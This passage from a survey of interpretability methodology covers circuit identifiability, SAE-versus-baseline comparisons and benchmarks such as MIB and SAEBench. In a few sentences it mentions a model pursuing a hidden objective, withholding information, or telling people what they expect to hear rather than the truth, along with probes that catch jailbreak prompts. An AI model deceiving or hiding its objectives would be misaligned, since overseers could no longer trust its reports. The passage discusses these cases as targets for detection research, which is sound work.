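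Wrong predictions are in bold. If A were the whole mechanism, ablating it would reduce the output to 0. The full network's output doesn't change, because B still carries the input, so the ablation rules out {A}. Ablating B rules out {B} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. The paper's proof sets the components to 1 instead, so intervening on A rules out {B} and intervening on B rules out {A}.

Ablating either component alone does not change the output, so a researcher who looked only for ablations that change it could easily conclude, wrongly, that neither component matters.

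The example also shows that a stable result need not be unique. If a search program tests circuits in alphabetical order and stops at the first small one that works, it will return {A} on every resample, with a Jaccard index of 1, even though {B} is just as faithful.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which predates this vocabulary, was a query of this richer kind. If the circuit is {A} and researchers remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs X, which reveals the problem.

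If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can rule out other perfect explanations but can't create new ones, so researchers can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer queries. They also may not know which queries to ask. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form more than 10⁴³ possible subsets, and a backup head may become active only for certain sentences or after several other heads have been removed.

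### Checking every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a real language model. In their 2025 paper on identifiability, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and looked for explanations made of logic gates.

Two explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail counted as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as one explanation being more detailed than another.

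One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is true. The intermediate steps differ, so an explanation that matches the network's internal computation should distinguish between the two algorithms.

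The team tried both of the field's main strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They tested every circuit in the network and found many that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour. For any one circuit, they also found several ways to assign logic gates to its neurons consistent with the activations.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, using interchange interventions. Suppose one step of the algorithm checks whether at least one input is true. Researchers run the network on the inputs (1, 0), but replace the activations that supposedly represent the result of this step with those from (0, 0). The result should now be false, so the output should change from 1 to 0. An algorithm gets a perfect score if the network responds as predicted to every swap. The team tested only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both got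 perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

These results clearly show that the field's usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. It is less clear how common the problem is in large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could differ. Language tasks have far more inputs, but language models also contain far more candidate circuits, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

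### Does the network have one true explanation?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. The paper distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

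This realist view fits the A OR B network well. The network uses two copies of the input, so {A} is incomplete even if it gives the right output. On this view, there is a right answer even when researchers find several faithful circuits, and they need better evidence to identify it.

But even if there is a right answer, researchers still need a way to recognise it. Interchange interventions are meant to check whether an algorithm's steps match the network's, and both XOR algorithms passed perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies to realists that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Realism therefore makes identifiability more important.

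Another reply is that scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and choose between them by simplicity and other virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to develop criteria for choosing between explanations. It applies these criteria to four methods, including SAEs and circuit analysis, and finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general laws.

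These virtues are most useful when the class of explanations is too flexible. If thousands of complicated probes fit the same data, a preference for simple ones removes many that fit by accident. The virtues are less useful when the network itself contains redundant pathways. In the A OR B network, {A} and {B} are symmetric, so any rule that treats the two components alike must rate them equally. In the exhaustive study, many incompatible circuits remained even after the team selected for both faithfulness and small size.

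Preferring simpler circuits can even mislead researchers if they do it too early. If they have run only the standard faithfulness test, this preference leads them to reject {A, B}, the only circuit that correctly predicts every intervention in the table. A defender could fairly reply that a good explanation should also cover more of the evidence, which favours {A, B}, but researchers can make that argument only after running the extra interventions.

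Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that allows this might be good enough. But that depends on the kind of control. For example, someone who trusted the circuit {A} and wanted to switch off the behaviour of the A OR B network would ablate A, but the behaviour would continue because B alone can produce it.

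When more than one explanation fits the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the tiny network, a researcher who had run only the standard test would report that either pathway is sufficient and that the test can't show whether the network uses one or both. An engineer who read that report would know to ablate A and B together.

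## Do interpretability methods beat simpler ones?

An engineer who wants to change what a model does may not need to explain it first. Suppose researchers find a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turn it up while the model is running, and the model starts mentioning the bridge in every answer. The demonstration is striking, but the engineer could also have asked the model to mention the bridge, and only a comparison of the two methods would show whether the feature is the better tool.

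Reformers ask for standard baselines because interpretability methods easily produce convincing examples like this one. Three simple methods recur in the recent tests:

- **Prompting** means telling the model in ordinary words what to do, or asking a language model whether a text contains some concept.
- **A linear probe** scores an activation h by the product h·w, where training sets the direction w to separate labelled examples with the concept from those without it.
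- **A difference of means** skips the training. Here w is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it.

Researchers can use either kind of direction w to detect a concept, by computing the score h·w, or to steer the model, by replacing h with h + αw during the run. α sets how strongly the model is steered.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAEs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. For each of 500 concepts per layer, it used 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included hard cases that used an ambiguous word in the wrong sense. For example, a test for rivers might include a text about a bank that lends money.

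The steering test measured how well each method could make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f). An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores zero because it doesn't follow the instruction.

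| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

The AUC is the probability that a method scores a random example with the concept higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small set of added weights.

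Prompting was by far the best method for steering, and the difference of means beat SAEs at both steering and detection. But the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE features. A paper that used only a probe as its steering baseline could have reported that SAEs beat the simpler method.

On the detection task, a classifier based on word counts, with no access to the model's internals, did about as well as the better SAE method. Wu and colleagues attribute its success to regularities in text written by language models. A high detection score here is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents.

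Wu and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results partly on the automatically written descriptions of their features. This seems right for detection, since using the labelled examples to choose features closed most of the gap. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, perhaps because the feature that best detects a concept isn't always the one that best produces it.

### Choosing better features to steer with

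In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag as its label if its activity closely matched the posts with that tag, and kept only the best matches. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though they still did worse than prompting.

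The paper's full title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is more than this comparison can support. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher here than in *AxBench*, so the new concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier concepts can't explain everything, because SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

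Wu and colleagues started with a concept and used the feature that was supposed to represent it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched a very large set of features for those that matched any tag well. Their result is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but it is little help to someone whose concept doesn't match any of those features.

Tuning probably explains less of the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature and state that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing a separate strength for each concept.

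### Probing with scarce or unreliable data

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might be most useful when labelled data are poor. If one SAE feature represents the right concept, a probe that uses only a few features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page.

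They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last word or word piece of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on those. For the baselines, they applied five standard methods to the raw activations, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network.

To compare them, the team imagined a practitioner choosing from a set of methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures its performance on separate test data. The team did this with and without SAE probes in the set. If adding them raises the average test score, they are worth having. This procedure stops SAE probes from appearing better just because researchers tried many versions.

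| Condition | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | SAE probes chosen for 14 tasks, average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | SAE probes often worse |

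In the last two conditions the validation data don't resemble the test data, so choosing by validation score would be misleading. The team instead compared a single SAE probe with an ordinary linear one.

A feature that detected the phrase "living room" failed under distribution shift. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the team translated the texts into French. The feature activated on the English words but not the French ones, so it did not represent the general idea of a living room.

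An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such an advantage. SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when both kinds of probe used only the last position in the text. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text while the baseline still used one position. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which positions to give more weight. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, the team calls its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier.

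The most favourable result for SAEs came from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature was active on sentences that were labelled grammatical but were plainly ungrammatical. A linear probe also found such sentences, but the SAE feature classified the mislabelled ones correctly considerably more often. However, the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

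### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a safety problem. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on prompts unlike the training data. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the team's post, the test prompts used new jailbreaks, and ordinary linear probes classified them almost perfectly. SAE probes did worse. The team announced that it was giving basic SAE research lower priority for the time being.

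Interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether SAEs represent concepts well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment also assumes that classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts. A team member replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. The team member added that the team had also changed its priorities because of other failed applications and known flaws in SAEs.

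Another commenter on Marks's thread pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE could then describe the model correctly and still score lower than a linear probe, which learns the benchmark's concept directly from the labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a better test of an explanation, but the original test is still relevant to a company that wants to block harmful requests.

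### What if the aim is discovery?

Unlike a probe, which can only find a concept that somebody has thought to label, an SAE might reveal one that nobody was looking for. For this reason, a later research agenda from Google DeepMind still includes SAEs as one of several ways to generate hypotheses. One of its examples is a study that ran answers from several chatbots through an open model, looked at which SAE features were active, and found that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually cautious.

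Discovery also needs baselines. Marks, who worked on an exercise in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. A fair comparison would give each method the same time and count how many of its hypotheses hold up on new data.

Marks puts more weight on another use. In one experiment, a classifier was meant to predict people's professions from their biographies, but it relied on gender. Researchers read descriptions of the SAE features it was using and removed the features about gender. Unlike most other methods, this did not require labelled data that separated gender from profession. But researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the technique will work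 on harder cases.

### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In another version, they trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

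| Version | Variation in activations explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different SAE designs. The editing test swaps feature activity between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

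The table's close matches to fully trained SAEs come from the random baseline whose directions could move during training, and those directions are not very random. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse on both measures, despite the abstract's claim that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs. If r is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the final direction can be as different from r as 0.8r + 0.6u. Training can choose u freely, so the final direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction. That leaves plenty of room for learning, since two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

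SAEs with random parts came closer to fully trained ones when the researchers used single features as probes. With random directions, the best feature for a concept was 70% accurate, the same as in a fully trained SAE. This is not very surprising, because a probe uses only a feature's activity, which the trained encoder still controls. More tellingly, accuracy was still 65% with a random encoder, where guessing would get 50%. Among more than 70,000 features, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

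The paper's strongest evidence that good scores can be misleading comes from artificial data. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

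### Contradictory explanations of DNA models

Biologists use neural networks to predict what stretches of DNA do, and often want to know which letters a prediction depends on. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that this work relies on anecdotes. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025, and found that 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half checked the explanations by eye, and only 2.81% validated them with laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successes, usually without saying how many other cases the researchers had examined.

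The language model's answers matched a manual check of 100 papers 98% of the time. But the search was broad and included abstracts that mentioned an "attention mechanism", which some researchers may have used only to improve predictions.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five explanation methods on transcription factors, proteins that control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. They trained three networks to predict whether each of five factors would bind to a DNA sequence. Each explanation method scored every position in the sequence by its importance to the prediction. For more than 88,000 sequences, a database gave the true position of the motif.

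The methods often disagreed. Across all the networks and factors, the average rank correlation between two methods' scores was at most 0.373 for any pair, and −0.021 for one pair. The pair that agreed most on the 20 most important positions had an average Jaccard index of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it as agreement on fewer than half.

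How well the explanations located the motifs also varied by transcription factor. In one network, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif. For MAX, which the researchers had also chosen as an easy case, the median was between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, most explanations missed the motif entirely. A paper that showed only a few well-chosen CTCF sequences would have made any of the five methods look good.

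An explanation that misses the motif could still describe the network accurately. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, so a network might predict binding from the overall mix of letters rather than the motif. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately, by hiding positions, starting with those ranked most important, and measuring how quickly the prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP it hardly changed, whichever method had ranked the positions, as expected if the network relied on a cue spread across the whole sequence.

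One proposal is modeled on clinical trials, which have to report adverse events as well as successes. Researchers would systematically check whether different methods agree and whether the explanations match both the network's decisions and known biology, and they would publish the failures.

### What makes a baseline fair?

Kantamneni and colleagues ask researchers to put as much effort into improving the baseline as into the new method. Effort is hard to measure, but researchers can at least report how many settings they tried for each method and what information each method received. Such reporting would have shown that the probes used only one position in the text, while the SAE methods they were compared with used all of it.

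The choice of test can also favour one side. One of the five DNA methods changes each position in turn and records the effect on the prediction. The faithfulness test also changes positions and records the effect, which gives that method an advantage.

Equal access to labels is harder to arrange, because the main attraction of SAEs is that they train without any. But doing without labels is not much of an advantage when they are as cheap as in *AxBench*, where each labelled example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so 144 cost under a cent.

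Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow instructions. This matters for testing how well researchers understand a model's internals, but not for a user who only wants the model to talk about baseball, since she benefits from that training too. Prompting would still be a poor substitute for examining a model's internals when the model might withhold information.

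Marks describes a case that suits interpretability better. A model might tell people what it thinks is true, or what it expects them to think is true. When people know the right answer, the response is the same either way, so researchers can't use ordinary labelled examples to tell which the model is doing. One commenter doubted that such problems would arise often if researchers worked as hard on collecting data as on interpretability. To test this, one team could try to build examples that separate the two behaviours while another looks for the difference in the model's activations.

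## Can the field agree on shared benchmarks?

If two teams test their methods on different models, with different data and different metrics, nobody can tell which method is better. A shared benchmark keeps all three the same. Computer vision researchers had ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so anyone could count a classifier's mistakes by comparing its answers with the labels.

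Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large trained network, so an interpretability benchmark needs a substitute for the right answer. Some researchers plant a known circuit in a small network, some measure causal effects in real models, and some combine several indirect measures of quality.

### Planting a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) starts from transformers built with Tracr. These transformers have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them might not work on ordinary transformers. The team used them as templates for training 85 more realistic models. An 86th model implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

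To plant a circuit, the researchers match each component of the template to a component of the new network. During training, they make the same interchange intervention in both, replacing an activation with one from another input, and adjust the new network until the two outputs agree. The network could still compute part of the answer outside the circuit, so they also swap activations there and penalise any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until every model passed both tests on all the validation data.

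Each method gives every connection an importance score and is graded by AUC, which here is the probability that a connection in the planted circuit scores higher than one outside it. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks whether the output changes, did best. It was significantly better than three of the others and statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, EAP-IG. One of the three, subnetwork probing, had done about as well as ACDC in an earlier comparison on a few tasks.

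This ranking may partly reflect how the team made the networks. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained them to a perfect score. EAP and subnetwork probing both rely on gradients, so they may do worse here than on ordinary networks. But EAP-IG also relies on gradients, and it did well.

The researchers checked how realistic their networks were and found that the weights had a similar distribution to those of a naturally trained network, unlike Tracr's. But each network contains only one algorithm, whereas a language model has to do many things at once. Components outside the planted circuits also affected the output when the team set their activations to zero, a method called zero ablation. This could mean that the planted circuits don't fully describe how the networks work, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

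In a forum discussion about methodology, one of InterpBench's creators defended testing methods on networks with known circuits. The creator argued that researchers who do this don't have to anticipate every way they might fool themselves. They only have to make the networks realistic enough, which the creator thought possible with better execution. The critic who had started the discussion agreed that the research was valuable, but argued that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network has learned, and that forcing it to learn a particular one may make the training or the algorithm unrealistic. The critic concluded that researchers can't simply try to raise their InterpBench scores the way developers do with tests of a model's abilities. The small gradients illustrate this problem, because they made the benchmark harder for some methods than for others, which the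 team did not intend.

### Measuring effects in real models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) grades a method by whether interventions based on the method's results have the expected effects. It uses four real models (GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B), plus a small network with a planted circuit as a check.

The main tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two extensively, and the team added the other two because researchers had not studied them as much. Anyone can submit results to two public leaderboards. The organisers calculate the scores on a private test set, whose indirect-object sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public test or training data.

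In the circuit track, a method typically ranks a model's connections by importance. The evaluators build ten circuits from the top of the ranking, containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. For each one, they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered input and measure the logit difference, m. Faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N is the full model, which scores 1, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, which scores 0.

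Mueller and colleagues noticed that some researchers had been using faithfulness to find the components that help a model do a task, while others had been using it to find every component that affects the task, including those that hinder it. The benchmark therefore has two scores, both based on a graph of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

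Here is an example with invented numbers and fewer circuit sizes:

| Connections kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

To estimate each area, take the average of two neighbouring values, multiply it by the gap between the two sizes, and add up the results:

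CPR = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 1.05 × 0.3 + 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.97

CMD = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

The circuit with half of the connections scores the right answer above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push the output towards the wrong answer. The wider margin improves the CPR but makes the CMD worse.

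Large circuits dominate both scores, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. With MIB's ten sizes, a method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would get a CMD of about 0.75, close to what random rankings got. A method that was perfectly faithful from 5% upwards and useless below that would score 0.03, and one that was perfectly faithful from 1% upwards would score 0.01. In GPT-2 small, those two explanations would have about 1,600 and 325 connections, so a small gap between two good scores can be important.

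EAP-IG had the best average score on both measures, with a few other methods close behind. Its CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random rankings. Circuits made of whole heads and layers did worse, probably because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. Methods also did better when they used the same kind of ablation as the evaluation, which is unsurprising because faithfulness is so sensitive to that choice.

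Exact activation patching, which EAP-IG approximates, had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. But on the planted circuit its AUC was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow. They also point out that the method tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several are ablated together.

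This result casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' claim that methods which fail on InterpBench's simple networks will also fail on state-of-the-art language models. Failing on a planted circuit doesn't rule out success on a real model, although GPT-2 small is not state of the art and exact patching also did badly on Qwen.

MIB's organisers also can't calculate whether a circuit is complete, because they don't know the true circuit. In the A OR B network, for example, a method would score no higher for finding both components than for finding just one.

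### Looking for a variable that may not exist

MIB's other track tests claims about what activations represent. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model has a variable for carrying the one. Given 17 + 25, researchers replace the activations that supposedly hold this variable with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

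The best method was usually distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the relevant directions by maximising this score on training examples. The other methods chose from existing features, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was a city's continent, DAS averaged 75% across Gemma's layers, compared with 66% for neurons and 64% for SAE features.

No method did better than chance at finding the carry variable in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues accept that Gemma may not have this variable, or may represent it in a form these methods can't detect. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. If Gemma adds numbers without carrying, a researcher who discovered this would learn something important about the model but still get a low score.

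### The 2025 shared task

Four teams with ten methods entered a competition based on MIB, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table gives the scores for indirect objects as of November 2025, for the EAP-IG baseline and one method from each of the three teams in the circuit track:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
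|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Averaging four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Tracing whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

A method's CMD and CPR can't come from the same circuits here, since an average faithfulness of 1.85 is far from 1. Presumably, the CPR circuits contain the most helpful connections, and the CMD circuits contain the most influential ones, whether they help or not. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits may be useful for finding out what helps the model, but a researcher who wants to explain its normal behaviour should not try to raise CPR.

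Arad and colleagues found no single best method, because the results depended on both the score and the model. Tracing whole paths did very well on GPT-2 small but was not much better than random on Qwen, where random rankings had a CMD of 0.72. The team also resampled the training examples and filtered out connections whose effects changed sign. This worked well on most tasks, so measuring instability can also help researchers find more faithful circuits. On the multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, filtering had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the baseline's 0.14.

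One team in the variable track added nonlinear steps to DAS, which raised the average score in Llama from 58% to 70% when the variable was a city's country. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that aren't in the model. A private test set doesn't prevent this, because a method that has learned to compute the variable itself will also work on new examples. They ask for more controls, and one option would be a null model with random weights.

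The leaderboard stayed open after the competition.

### Scoring SAEs without a right answer

Developers have mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with only a few active features. This can be misleading, because an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, without explaining anything.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore combined eight measures:

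- **Reconstruction:** how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it.
- **Sparse probing:** whether one or a few features can detect a known concept, such as sentiment.
- **Absorption:** whether features have odd gaps, as when a "starts with S" feature misses 5% of the words that start with S.
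- **RAVEL:** whether swapping features between cities changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the features for one concept harms only the probe for that concept.

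The team trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features, were slightly worse at reconstruction. But they did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them.

*SAEBench* mainly compares SAEs with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods do better than SAEs on several of the tasks, as simpler methods also did in *AxBench*.

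Chanin, a co-author of the benchmark, later found serious faults in it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features deleted, the TPP score averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as the average score, before a single run of each could reliably separate them. A newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets needed a difference of only 0.008. The benchmark's designers had required every measure to be deterministic, but a score that is repeatable with a fixed seed can still vary widely between seeds.

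Chanin also tested copies of SAEs saved throughout training. With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if the untrained SAEs were better. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores when many features were deleted. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design now rests mainly on the other three.

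Small improvements are harder to detect than differences between designs. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and scored them in 34 ways. Only seven of the scores could be used to distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. The scores' rankings of very different SAEs were moderately correlated (0.44 on average), but their rankings of similar ones were hardly correlated at all (0.08). This is a problem because papers on new SAE designs often report small improvements.

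Even researchers who study only SAEs have more than one benchmark to choose from, including *CE-Bench* (2025), which also evaluates their interpretability.

### Should definitions come first?

Researchers may disagree about benchmarks because they disagree about what explanations are for. The ICML position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers developed methods before they had agreed on clear goals and ways to evaluate them, so the results are hard to compare or build on.

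Researchers used a language model to survey 617 papers from three machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined a goal and 11% included a study with users. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of a small sample of 25 answers. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

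Their example of a well-defined goal is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would alter a decision. A rejected borrower might learn that the bank's model would have approved her loan if her income had been $2,000 higher. Researchers can check whether this is true and whether a smaller change would have been enough.

Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a single universal benchmark, because different people need explanations for different tasks. They propose that researchers show that an automated score predicts how well people do a particular task with the explanations, such as debugging a model, before using it as a cheaper substitute for a study with people. Neither MIB nor SAEBench has passed such a test. But the paper mainly criticises methods presented as useful to stakeholders, so the proposal applies less to researchers who study a model's internals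 for scientific reasons.

In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal retrospective on the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes that the field will eventually agree on a challenge that plays the role of ImageNet. This is compatible with the paper if the challenge comes after agreement on goals, but the challenge would still need a source of ground truth. ImageNet had one because people could label its photographs by looking at them.

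One objection to the paper is that deep learning methods succeeded before there was a theory to explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those methods had measurable results, while explainability researchers have no clear sign of whether they are making progress. This is a good reason not to rely on new methods alone, but it is also a reason to build benchmarks now, because a clear measure of progress allowed deep learning to advance without much theory.

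Building a benchmark can also help clarify definitions. MIB's organisers had to decide what they meant by faithfulness before they could score it, and in doing so they separated two goals that other researchers had mixed together. The position paper allows for this, saying that researchers can start from definitions, evaluations or applications as long as they eventually make them consistent with one another.

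Researchers may still go on optimising a score after its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "living benchmark" and intend to update it as methods improve. They could use those updates to replace a doubtful hypothesis such as the carry variable, but they would then have to retest older methods because old and new scores would not be comparable.

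## Who should check published findings, and how?

Benchmarks can rank methods, but somebody still has to check whether a particular published explanation is right. Peer reviewers do some of this checking, though they sometimes approve papers that contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a case.

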